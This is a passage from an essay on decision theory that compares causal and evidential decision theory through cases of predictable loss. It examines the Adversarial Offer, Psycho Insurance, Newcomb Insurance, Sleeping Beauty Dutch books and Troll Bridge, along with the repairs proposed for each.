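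CDT also changes its advice about committing to one box after a Newcomb predictor has examined the agent, but the examination explains that change. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that CDT changes its advice only because it treats the present choice differently from past and future ones. But this fault may be widespread. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the assumptions behind such criticisms would imply that every decision theory satisfying two attractive postulates is at fault.

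Jack Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* uses a similar case, which builds on the *Frustrater*, a problem he devised with Ian Wells. An envelope contains $40, and boxes A and B contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor put all $100 in B if it expected the agent to take A, and in A if it expected her to take B. If it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The causal values of the two boxes always total $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more. That is more than the envelope's $40, so CDT never recommends the envelope.

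In *Two Rooms*, the agent can enter a room where she gets $35 or a room where she faces the Frustrater. She knows that in the second room she would take a box and probably find it empty. CDT therefore recommends the $35, although she could get $40 for certain in the second room. Spencer argues that a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees a larger sum to a decision that forces her to accept a smaller one. He thinks her mistake is being disposed to take a box, and that choosing the first room is sensible protection against that disposition.

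Spencer doesn't think every avoidable loss over several choices is irrational. He describes an insurance problem in which a causal agent accepts a sure loss of $15 when she could have had a sure gain of $25. He excuses this loss because her earlier and later selves disagree about which combination of choices is best, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. The excuse doesn't apply in Two Rooms. If she thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, both selves give each plan that starts with the second room a higher causal value than $35.

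The excuse also fails for the 20-cent payment. Suppose the buyer is sure that the seller expected him to buy a box, but has no idea which. On Monday, he assigns a causal value of 50 cents to refusing to pay and then buying a particular box, zero to refusing and buying nothing, and −20 cents to paying. He ranks these plans in the same order on Tuesday. He therefore pays for the plan he ranks last on both days, because he doesn't trust himself to carry out the one he ranks first.

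### Must the seller know more than the buyer?

In a genuine Dutch book, the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. The seller seems to break this rule, since she has made a prediction that the buyer hasn't seen. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that an outside predictor can make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to her closed. If she never looks inside, she has the same information about the contents as the buyer. She profits by relying on the predictor's 75% accuracy, which the buyer also believes in.

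This removes the seller's advantage, but the predictor still has one. Unlike the sale of the two rain tickets, the Adversarial Offer works only if someone has learned something about the buyer.

The buyer knows that the predictor has an advantage and how large it is. Before choosing, he would accept a bet at suitable odds that whichever box he buys will be empty, but under CDT he can't use that belief when he decides whether to buy. Other people who lose to a better-informed opponent may have had no way of knowing about the opponent's advantage. The buyer did know, so it doesn't follow from his loss to a better-informed opponent that he reasoned well and was merely unlucky.

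### When the buyer knows everything the predictor used

Suppose the boxes are red and blue, and the predictor asks customers which colour they prefer. Three quarters of the people who buy a box choose their favourite colour, so the predictor expects everyone to do this. A buyer who knows the method and remembers answering "red" can work out that the red box is empty and the blue one holds $3. He buys the blue box and makes $2. If the predictor reverses its rule for people like him and he knows that too, he buys the red box.

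Adding noise to the prediction doesn't let the seller profit if the noise is independent of the buyer's choice given everything the buyer knows. The buyer's choice is then no evidence about what is in the boxes. CDT recommends a box that the buyer thinks has at least an even chance of holding money. That chance is the same given that he buys it, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents under either theory, and EDT now recommends buying too. The prediction is right about him at most half the time. The predictor can do no better than toss a coin, and the seller then loses 50 cents per sale on average.

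In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a predictor can be right 99% of the time using only what the participants know. A participant who works out the prediction has no incentive to make it false, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the prediction. A buyer in the Adversarial Offer, however, makes money by making the prediction false, so accuracy above one half can't last among causal buyers who know what the predictor knows. Such a buyer would also refuse to pay 20 cents on Monday, because he would expect to profit on Tuesday.

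The 75% in the original story is the buyer's estimate, given everything he knows, so the story assumes that the predictor has relevant information that he lacks. A little such information is enough. With $3 in the boxes, the seller profits if the prediction is right more than two thirds of the time. If its accuracy is only 1/2 + *ε*, she can still profit by replacing the $3 with an amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2*ε*).

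For example, suppose a brain scan detects a trait hidden from the buyer, and predictions based on it are right 55% of the time. The seller could set the prize in a box at $2.10. The box he buys is then worth 0.45 × $2.10, or 94.5 cents, on average, so at a price of $1 she makes an average of 5.5 cents. By the causal calculation, he still expects to gain at least 5 cents. He would lose money on average even if he could predict his own choice much better than the scan can.

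The seller's advantage can also come from finishing a calculation before the buyer does. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller knows its code. She can run a copy to find out what it will choose. The buyer may have access to its own code, and so to every fact she used, but it hasn't yet computed the result. It can't reliably use the result to choose the other box, because then the copy would have done the same and the result would have been different.

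### Can the buyer avoid being predictable?

The predictor only has to do better than chance, and most people are somewhat predictable even when it costs them money. This is a reply to causal theorists who might say that nobody can predict a good causal decision theorist well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, where each player tries to avoid the move the other expects. One online program predicts people's moves from their earlier ones, using data from other players. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. The players knew their own earlier moves, but not the patterns the program had found in other people's play.

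The theorist could insist that following CDT requires being unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unsatisfactory because no deterministic program with known code could then follow CDT. The theorist could also say that CDT isn't meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller's offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists use to show what is distinctive about CDT.

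Giving the buyer a coin does not reliably protect them from the seller. CDT never strictly prefers tossing it, because the causal value of the toss is only an average of the values of the two boxes. A buyer who is indifferent between the boxes may instead choose the one that comes first alphabetically, which the seller can exploit. The seller might also break the tie by putting an extra cent in one box.

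Some buyers would toss the coin whenever they could. The seller could leave both boxes empty if she predicted this, but then a buyer who expected her to do so might keep his dollar. Her scheme works better if she can empty the boxes after seeing him reach for the coin. Tossing it would then *cause* the boxes to be empty, so CDT advises against it. He goes back to choosing a box without the coin and loses money as before.

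### Ratifiable choices and indecision

Causal theorists can also change the rule, for example by adopting Jeffrey's requirement that the choice be ratifiable. But none of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he supposes that he will buy one box, the other looks better. If he supposes that he will buy neither, he thinks there is a 75% chance that both are full, so buying one looks well worth the price.

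With a coin the seller couldn't predict, the buyer would have a ratifiable option. He could choose between the boxes at even odds and gain 50 cents on average. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects him to randomise, that option stops being ratifiable too. The buyer would then have to hide even the fact that he was randomising.

Schwarz defends a version of this approach in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the options by the credences the buyer has before deliberating. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the chosen option must have the highest causal value at the time of choice. No option meets this condition, so the buyer should remain undecided between the boxes. If the predictor can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer gains 50 cents on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.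 He also does better than a follower of EDT, who buys nothing.

Even indecision is unstable if the predictor can foresee how it will end. Schwarz says that buying nothing then seems better than buying a box, which would remove the problem. He also considers the possibility that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options, in which case paying 20 cents is reasonable for someone who expects to buy a box on Tuesday.

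The 50-cent calculation is a problem for the first suggestion because it holds for every set of credences, including the buyer's last ones before he acts. By the causal formula, buying nothing is always worse than buying one of the boxes. Schwarz's intuition that buying nothing is better is surely right, but it seems to depend on what a purchase would indicate about the box.

### Choosing a policy

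Another repair tells the agent to follow the policy that CDT would have chosen earlier. On Monday, the buyer compares four policies: pay the 20 cents, buy the first box, buy the second box, or buy nothing. Buying nothing is certain to leave him 20 cents better off than paying, so he won't pay.

This removes the certain loss, but he may still buy a box. The prediction was made on Sunday, so a policy chosen on Monday can't influence it, and at least one policy of buying a box has a causal value of 50 cents or more. The revised rule replaces a certain loss of 20 cents with an average loss of 25 cents. Choosing the policy before Sunday would help, because the policy could then influence the prediction and buying nothing would have the highest causal value.

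The rule's recommendation therefore depends on the date from which it chooses the policy, and trivial facts can change that date. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. A predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the rule uses the policy that CDT would have chosen before her first decision, it recommends taking one box, because on Thursday a commitment could still have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would be on Saturday, after the scan, and the rule would recommend taking both boxes.

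It is also unclear whose policy the rule should consider. If the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision, and the two share a bank account, have the same beliefs and both follow CDT, she will pay the 20 cents to protect him from his own choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't see how the policy rule should deal with this.

### Imprecise probabilities

Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about a buyer who doesn't settle on a single set of probabilities. He might take seriously one distribution in which the first box is almost certainly empty and another in which the second is. If he judges each purchase by the distribution that is worst for it, each is worth about −$1, so he buys neither and has no reason to pay to avoid the offer. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because this pays $1,000 more under every distribution.

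This is the only one of their repairs that avoids both losses and keeps two-boxing without assuming anything about what the predictor can foresee. But it makes the buyer very cautious. Suppose somebody who knew nothing about the buyer had put $3 in one of the boxes. If the buyer considered the same two distributions, he would turn down both boxes, although one of them must be a bargain. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept one of two such complementary bets. Seamus Bradley, whose work Oesterheld and Conitzer cite, argues that an agent with imprecise probabilities need not.

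### Would risk aversion be enough?

A causal agent could also be cautious while keeping a single set of probabilities. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, applies the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of this kind of caution to the Frustrater. To value an option, the agent starts with its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility, but if *r*(*p*) = *p*², she gives less weight to improvements she isn't sure of getting.

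Suppose she gives a 50% chance to the predictor having expected the envelope and 25% to each box. Box A then has a 75% chance of holding at least $50 and a 25% chance of holding $100, so its risk-weighted value is

$$0.75^2 \times 50 + 0.25^2 \times 50 = 31.25$$

Box B has the same value, so she takes the $40 envelope. If she expects to do that, she also chooses the second room in Two Rooms.

The advice depends on her credences. If she is confident enough that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, she thinks each box probably holds $50 and prefers to take a box. Solomon therefore also considers an agent who keeps adjusting her credences as she deliberates. If the predictor is 90% accurate, she ends up about 85% sure that she will take the envelope, but indifferent between all three options. Solomon claims only that taking the envelope can be rational, not that every rational agent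 must take it.

In the Adversarial Offer, the same risk function gives a box with an even chance of holding money a value of −1 + 3 × 0.5², or −25 cents. A buyer who gives both boxes an even chance turns them down. But if the prediction is right 90% of the time, the seller can use $6 instead of $3. At least one box always has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full, so its risk-weighted value is at least −1 + 6 × 0.5², or 50 cents, and he buys. He pays $1 for a box that holds only 60 cents on average, so she makes an average of 40 cents. Risk aversion raises the accuracy she needs, but with this risk function she can still profit in the same way whenever the accuracy is above 75%.

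### Psycho Insurance

The Adversarial Offer leaves a causal agent with no stable choice. *Psycho Insurance*, a case in Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, has stable choices, but one of them leads to a certain loss. The agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing costs $1 if a reliable predictor expected it and pays $1 if the predictor didn't. Afterwards, before learning the result, the agent can bet that the prediction was right. The bet pays 50 cents if the prediction was right and costs $1.50 if it was wrong.

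| | Predictor expected pressing | Predictor expected not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

The bet is attractive to anyone who thinks the prediction is more than 75% likely to be right, so the agent expects to accept it. Pressing then loses 50 cents for certain. Not pressing has a causal value of 0.5 − 2*c*, where *c* is the agent's probability that the predictor expected pressing, and this is worse than losing 50 cents when *c* is above 0.5. Ahmed concludes that in that case CDT recommends pressing and betting, although the agent could have done neither and lost nothing. The seller doesn't need to know what the predictor expected.

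As in the Adversarial Offer, the scheme fails if the agent can work out the prediction. An agent who knows that the predictor expected pressing can avoid a loss by doing nothing. An agent who knows that the predictor expected no pressing can press, refuse the bet and collect $1.

Schwarz replies that *c* will change during deliberation, because an agent who becomes convinced that it won't press also becomes convinced that the predictor foresaw this. If the predictor can foresee how indecision ends, there are three stable states. The agent can settle on pressing and expect to lose 50 cents, settle on not pressing and expect to gain 50 cents, or remain evenly undecided and expect to break even. Under Schwarz's version of CDT, the agent chooses the best of these, so it doesn't press, accepts the bet and probably gains 50 cents. A version that accepts any stable state may still allow the certain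 loss.

Schwarz doubts that settling on pressing is stable even then. An agent who has settled on pressing believes that the predictor expected it to press. When it considers not pressing, the agent might keep this belief and conclude that the prediction would be wrong. It would then refuse the bet and break even, which is better than losing 50 cents.

The best-equilibrium rule avoids the loss, but it departs from the causal comparison that the agent makes during deliberation. Suppose *c* starts at 0.7. Not pressing then has a causal value of −90 cents, against −50 cents for pressing, so pressing looks better. If the agent leans towards pressing, *c* rises and pressing looks better still. To reach the better state, the agent has to disregard this comparison and consider how much it would expect to get after settling on each act, which is very close to how EDT evaluates acts. The rule also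 doesn't help with the Adversarial Offer if the predictor can foresee how indecision ends, because that problem then has no stable state to select.

### Could anyone set up Newcomb Insurance?

In Ahmed's *Newcomb Insurance*, the transparent box is empty, the opaque one holds $100 or nothing, and the participant then bets on whether the prediction was right. At the second stage, CDT recommends betting that the prediction was right, even though it rejects every plan that includes that bet.

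Neal thinks a predictor using statistics could create a real Newcomb problem. But he argues that nobody could set up the insurance problem by ordinary means, because causal reasoning can make a participant in it change her mind repeatedly.

Suppose she chooses a plan for both stages and expects her later self to follow it. CDT leaves her two plans. One-boxing and betting that the prediction is wrong pays $75 for certain. Two-boxing and making the same bet pays $175 if the predictor expected one box and −$25 if it expected two. If *p* is her probability that it expected one box, the second plan is worth 200*p* − 25 dollars, which beats the first when *p* is above 1/2. But if she leans towards two boxes, *p* falls below 1/2 and one-boxing looks better. If she then leans towards one box, *p* rises again.

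Neal shows how the agent might finish deliberating by imagining a display that reads "1" or "2" and a button that switches it. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, and her choice is whatever the display shows when a hidden timer runs out. During those minutes she keeps pressing the button as *p* moves above and below 1/2. The display shows each number about half the time, so following CDT makes her final choice random from her point of view, as if she had flipped a coin, though she doesn't have one.

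If she believes that the predictor can't foresee the result, her choice is independent of the prediction. Let *q* be her probability of ending with one box. The chance that the prediction is right is then

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

When *p* is 1/2, the chance that the prediction is right is also 1/2, whatever *q* is. But the bet on a right prediction is worth making only if that chance is above 3/4. She therefore can't rationally believe that the predictor is as accurate as the problem requires, even if it has an excellent record with other people.

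Neal also tries putting *b* dollars in the transparent box. The agent's deliberation then balances at *p* = 1/2 − *b*/200, and accuracy above 3/4 would require *b* to be more than 50. But with *b* that large, one-boxing and betting on a wrong prediction no longer pays more than two-boxing and betting on a right one, so two-boxing is better whatever the predictor expected and the original puzzle disappears.

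The predictor could restore the puzzle by predicting when she will press the button. Neal thinks this would require a detailed simulation of her thoughts, because a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could change the timing. But if she might be the simulation, CDT, like EDT, recommends one-boxing and betting that the prediction is right, with an expected payoff close to $125. Once she supposes the other version of her has adopted this plan, no other plan looks better. Neal doubts that even a very good simulation could follow such unstable deliberation.

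Neal's argument applies to participants who choose whole plans by CDT. Someone who assumes that she will later bet on a right prediction doesn't keep changing her mind in the same way. If she thinks the predictor expected one box, one-boxing looks better, and leaning towards it makes her more confident. The same happens with two boxes. Neal acknowledges that this looks stable, but suspects that it might not survive her noticing that her choice depends entirely on her first guess. He also argues that the problem can't exclude participants who keep changing their minds, since it is meant to test the reasoning that makes them do so.

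People who try to be unpredictable often aren't, as the rock-paper-scissors program shows. It won about 62% of the rounds that weren't draws, with the advantage of watching each player repeatedly. That is well short of the 75% that Newcomb Insurance needs for a single choice, so Neal may be right about that problem, at least with Ahmed's payoffs. The Adversarial Offer is much easier to set up. A buyer who keeps switching between the boxes is safe only if his final choice is completely unpredictable, because the seller can adjust the money in the boxes to profit from any accuracy above one half.

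## Do the rival rules pass the same test?

An agent who follows EDT buys neither box in the Adversarial Offer, so she has no reason to pay 20 cents to avoid it. But following EDT also leads to predictable losses, many of which come from what an agent learns, or might learn, before she acts.

### When the boxes are transparent

Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and that a 99% accurate predictor filled the larger one if it expected the agent to take only that box. Before looking, she knows that she will take both boxes once she has looked, because her choice will no longer be evidence about anything she can't see. She therefore expects to find the larger box empty, and to get about $11,000 on average. If she could bind herself now to taking one box, and the predictor would have foreseen that, she could expect $990,000. Under EDT she should pay up to $979,000 to be bound,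 even though she would pay up to $1,000 to be released once she saw the contents.

Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this with CDT, which recommends paying for a commitment only until the predictor examines the agent. Under EDT, the agent still wants the commitment after the examination, until she looks. They don't count either reversal as a strong objection, because an identifiable event explains each one.

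Demski has argued that EDT gives the same advice earlier and later whenever payoffs depend only on what the agent actually does. With transparent boxes, payoffs also depend on what she would do if she saw something else. FDT recommends one box even when the million is visible, so it avoids the reversal in EDT's advice.

### What would she pay not to know?

If she can't bind herself, she may pay to keep the box closed. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) describes a case called *Optional Newcomb*, in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor has predicted both whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take. If she doesn't pay, she will see the contents and take both boxes, so she expects the opaque box to be empty. If she pays, she will take only the opaque box and expects to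 find the million in it. EDT recommends paying, and if the predictor is 99% accurate, it recommends paying any price up to $979,000.

With the two-category predictor, a participant seemed justified in making a similar payment, of up to $457,800, to avoid learning her category. That figure depends on treating refusing the information and taking one box as a single choice that she hasn't foreseen. Making that choice then raises her probability of being in the second category from 0.2 to 0.733.

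But a participant who knows that she follows EDT can work out in advance that she would take one box if she stayed ignorant. If she is typical of her category in this respect, this is already evidence about her category, and she has it whether or not she accepts the information. Her probability of being in the second category is 0.733 before she decides. Learning her category and taking both boxes is then worth about $771,000, while staying ignorant and taking one box is worth about $770,000, so she should pay up to $1,000 to learn her category.

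The table gives the values in between, assuming that a request for the information is not itself evidence about her category.

| Her credence that she would one-box if she stayed ignorant | Value of learning her category, then taking both boxes | Value of refusing the information and taking one box | Most she would pay to stay ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (the population rate) | $312,000 | $770,000 | $458,000 |
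| 0.5 | $501,000 | $770,000 | $269,000 |
| 0.9 | $717,000 | $770,000 | $53,000 |
| 0.99 | $766,000 | $770,000 | $4,000 |
| 1 | $771,000 | $770,000 | Nothing; she would pay $1,000 to learn it |

She would pay nothing once she is about 99.8% sure of what she would do. So the objection that EDT recommends paying to stay ignorant is much weaker when the agent knows her own decision rule.

Such knowledge doesn't help in Optional Newcomb, because the predictor there has also foreseen whether she will pay. Even if she is nearly sure she will pay, an unexpected refusal would be a sign that the predictor had foreseen it and left the box empty.

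### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein don't think Optional Newcomb is the worst case for EDT, since paying the dollar at least stops the agent's later self from making a choice she now disapproves of. In another of their cases, *Torture*, the agent, John, has no such later choice to prevent. Kidnappers toss a coin and will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light that is green with 90% probability after heads and red with 90% probability after tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, whatever the coin showed. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time he saw red.

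John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure he will be tortured. If he does pay, he may be in the second round, looking at a red light he rigged himself, or he may have seen a green light in the first round. Counting each sighting of a red light equally gives him about an 87% probability of torture if he pays. EDT recommends paying if he cares enough about that three-point difference, even though the coin landed before he saw anything. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar.

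The result depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. Some philosophers hold that he learns only that he sees red at least once. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that, on this view, paying is no better news than not paying. They also concede that EDT with a ratifiability requirement would probably not recommend paying.

In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein published a related case, *XOR Blackmail*, which Isaacs and Levinstein also count against EDT. In Fallenstein's version, an automated trader sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher can find out whether the scandal is real and can reliably predict what the trader will do. The researcher writes to demand money in just two situations: there is no scandal and the trader will pay, or there is a scandal and the trader won't.

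When the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal. If the demand is for $1 million, EDT compares losing $1 million with losing $150 million and recommends paying, even though paying does nothing to prevent scandals. With a perfect predictor, a trader disposed to pay loses $1,596,000 on average, counting the scandals that occur without any letter, and a trader disposed to refuse loses $600,000. A trader who followed EDT and knew of the scheme in advance would try to block the researcher's messages.

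The demand fails if the trader knows everything the prediction was based on and can work out what the researcher predicted. If the researcher predicted payment, the letter proves that there is no scandal, so the trader can keep its money. If the researcher predicted refusal, the letter proves that there is a scandal, and paying won't help.

### A game in which EDT earns less

One-boxers often argue from results: if two-boxing is so rational, why are two-boxers poorer? Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, turns the question round with a game that has no boxes. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who can't see the coin then guesses how it landed. The demon has already predicted the player's strategy, almost infallibly, and uses the prediction and the announcement to make its guess. If these tell it nothing about the coin, or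 if the announcement surprises it, it guesses at random. The player's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends "Up". After tails, the value of each announcement depends on what the demon expected the player to do after tails:

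| Announcement after tails | Demon expected "Up" | Demon expected "Down" |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| "Down" | 22 | 44 |

Because the demon is almost always right, EDT compares 34 with 44 and recommends "Down". The player's announcements then reveal the coin, and she averages (40 + 44)/2, or 42. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT recommends "Up", the row with the larger total (74 against 66). A player who always announces "Up" reveals nothing about the coin, so the demon guesses at random and she averages 127.

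Weatherson doesn't conclude that CDT is better. Causal theorists disagree about this game, and some of their theories also recommend "Down". The ordinary causal formula recommends "Up" after tails if the player thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the demon predicted "Up".

The result also depends on a payoff that is irrelevant to the disputed choice. If the prize of 400 were below 60, EDT would do better on average, although neither theory would change its advice about what to announce after tails. Weatherson infers that a follower of EDT can't consistently argue for one-boxing from average winnings. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that average winnings have limits as a test, because someone could always design a problem that rewards followers of a particular theory.

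The evidential player wins less here than she could have, again because of something she has learned, though she doesn't lose money. Before seeing the coin, she would pay up to 85 to bind herself to "Up", because that policy is worth 127 to her and her actual policy is worth 42. Once she has seen tails, she prefers "Down".

### Sleeping Beauty's bets

An evidential agent can also face a genuine Dutch book. The known example builds on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters toss a fair coin while Beauty sleeps. They wake her once, on Monday, if it lands heads, and twice, on Monday and Tuesday, if it lands tails. On waking, she remembers no earlier waking and doesn't know the day. "Halfers" hold that she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" say 1/3.

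Christopher Hitchcock gives a simple Dutch book against causal halfers. Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. At each waking he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. She considers each bet fair, and would be keen to buy it if the terms were slightly better. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and gains 10. If it lands tails, she gains 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 overall either way. An evidential halfer declines the waking bet, because buying it now is a sign that she buys it at every waking, which doubles her loss on that bet if the coin landed tails.

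Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) reports a proof by Rachael Briggs that evidential halfers and causal thirders are both safe from Dutch books as long as Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer then drops that condition. In his version, Beauty always wakes on both days. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

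Before the experiment, the bookmaker offers a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin toss resulted in grey. Whenever Beauty wakes in a white or black room, he offers a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin toss resulted in the opposite colour.

| | Second coin chose grey | Second coin chose the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white or black rooms | −24 | +9, twice |
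| Total | −2 | −2 |

Everyone accepts the first bet. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. There are three equally likely possibilities: it is Monday with a grey room to come, Monday with a black room to come, or Tuesday after a black room. Two of the three involve a black room, where she faces the same bet. The colours are interchangeable, so accepting now is strong evidence that she accepts there too. EDT therefore values the bet at

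$$\tfrac{2}{3}(9 + 9) - \tfrac{1}{3}(24) = 4$$

and she accepts. CDT counts only the present bet, which is worth ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24, or −2, so a causal Beauty declines and is safe.

Conitzer attributes the error to a biased sample. In a white room, Beauty can rule out the one sequence in which accepting in a black room would cost her money, so the connection between the two rooms counts only in favor of accepting. The bookmaker has no unfair advantage. He could sleep through the experiment beside her and lose the same memories, and she could know his whole strategy from the start and still lose.

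An evidential theorist could deny that a choice in one room is evidence about a choice in the other. Conitzer finds this unreasonable if, for example, Beauty knows that room colour has no effect on the part of her brain that makes decisions. The Dutch book still works if she is only 99% confident that she would choose the same way in both rooms. It fails if she already knows, independently of her choice in this room, what she does in the black room. The other bet is then the same whether she accepts or declines this one, and the present bet is worth −2 under EDT, as it is under CDT.

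The Dutch book doesn't depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account. One wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black ones. Together they are certain to lose 2. He grants that a loss shared between two people is weaker evidence of irrationality, though these two want exactly the same thing.

In *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, Korzukhin (2020) constructs a Dutch book against causal thirders in a generalised Sleeping Beauty problem. Since Hitchcock's book works against causal halfers, he concludes that CDT is open to a Dutch book whether halfers or thirders are right about Beauty's beliefs. He argues that this is because CDT lets the values of outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence her decision. In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, for example, the agent knows that nobody takes both boxes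 and leaves with $1,001,000, but the causal formula gives that outcome some weight whenever she is unsure what she will do.

This may well explain what goes wrong for CDT, but a rule can avoid this fault and still be unsafe. EDT gives such outcomes no weight, yet Conitzer's Beauty still loses when she follows it.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's contract doesn't lead him to recommend EDT, partly because of a puzzle about logic. In *Troll Bridge*, an essay that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put, but if it crosses for a stupid reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

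The agent follows EDT and is certain of anything it can prove. Because EDT can't evaluate an act with zero probability, the agent also has a safeguard called the *chicken rule*: if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses. The troll counts this as a stupid reason. If the agent's logic is consistent, the safeguard will never operate, but by a famous result of Gödel's the agent can't prove that its own logic is consistent. It then reasons as follows:

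1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. I would have expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so only the chicken rule could have made me cross. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
3. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.

By Löb's theorem, if a system of this kind can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true", it can prove the claim itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to −10, so it does not cross.

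The agent refuses to cross however unlikely it thinks it is that its logic is inconsistent, and it would still refuse if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit. Caution might be a reasonable ground for refusing if the agent thought an inconsistency was likely, but it doesn't explain refusing in these cases. *Troll Bridge* compares the case to the smoking lesion, since the agent rejects an act because performing it would be a sign of an internal defect.

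A causal rule can escape the argument at its second step. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski imagines a rule that gives crossing a causal value of +10 without deriving it from what the agent can prove about crossing. If there were a proof of disaster, an agent using this rule would still cross, and for a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. The argument therefore fails, and no proof of disaster exists. The agent crosses safely, and its conditional expectation of crossing can also be +10. Its causal and evidential values then agree, so a bookmaker has nothing to exploit. They differ only under the false supposition that a proof of disaster exists.

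Demski has not yet constructed a general rule that behaves like this, and the puzzle itself is open to dispute. One reader of *Troll Bridge* thinks the agent's reasoning is sane, since crossing would show that it had "proved" its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply in the discussion is that an agent must work out an act's consequences before calling it insane. A chess player who rejected a move because only a madman would play it, without looking at the resulting position, might miss the best move.

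### What does a predictable loss show?

The costs in these cases are of different kinds.

| Case | Rule | Predictable cost | What changes between the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer | CDT | 25 cents on average | There is only one decision |
| Adversarial Offer with an opt-out | CDT | 20 cents for certain | Nothing relevant |
| Optional Newcomb | EDT | A $1 fee, though she expects to win the million | If she doesn't pay, she sees the contents |
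| Coins and signals | EDT | 85 less on average than always announcing "Up" | She sees the coin |
| White and black rooms | EDT | 2 for certain | Beauty loses a memory and sees a colour |

A certain loss is better evidence against a rule than an average loss, because an argument from averages that only one side accepts may be circular. But here a certain loss always requires more than one decision, so a defender of the rule can blame the loss on a conflict between the agent's earlier and later viewpoints.

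The case for treating a diachronic Dutch book as proof of irrationality is strongest when nothing relevant happens between the decisions, as with the buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday. The dispute about averages doesn't excuse him, because he himself agrees that he faces the expected loss he is paying to escape. Many decision theorists also use Dutch books to argue for maximising expected utility, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept those arguments but reject this one.

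Schwarz replies that an agent controls only her present choice. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* he supports this by adding to Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee. An agent who chose a whole plan by his version of CDT would toss the coin to decide how many boxes to take, then bet that the prediction was wrong, for an average of $75. If she chooses one step at a time, she takes one box, bets that the prediction was right, and expects $125. Her separate choices differ from the plan she would have chosen, but she expects more money from them. A mismatch between plan and action is therefore not always a defect, even though another sequence of choices would have paid $50 more whatever the predictor had expected.

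*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that an agent can be exploitable even if she values things consistently. In one of its examples, an agent paired with a causal decision theorist opens a box because leaving it shut would cost her $15 on average. Somebody can make money from such agents, but that doesn't make her choice a mistake.

Schwarz's defence works well for transparent boxes and for Weatherson's game, where the agent learns something that gives her a reason to choose differently. It is less convincing for the 20-cent payment, where the buyer learns nothing between the two decisions. Conitzer's Dutch book is an intermediate case. Beauty's situation does change, but her loss comes from a bet that she would have judged bad before she went to sleep, when she already knew she would accept it.

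Nor can a causal theorist use Conitzer's book to claim that CDT is the safer rule, given the books by Hitchcock and Korzukhin.
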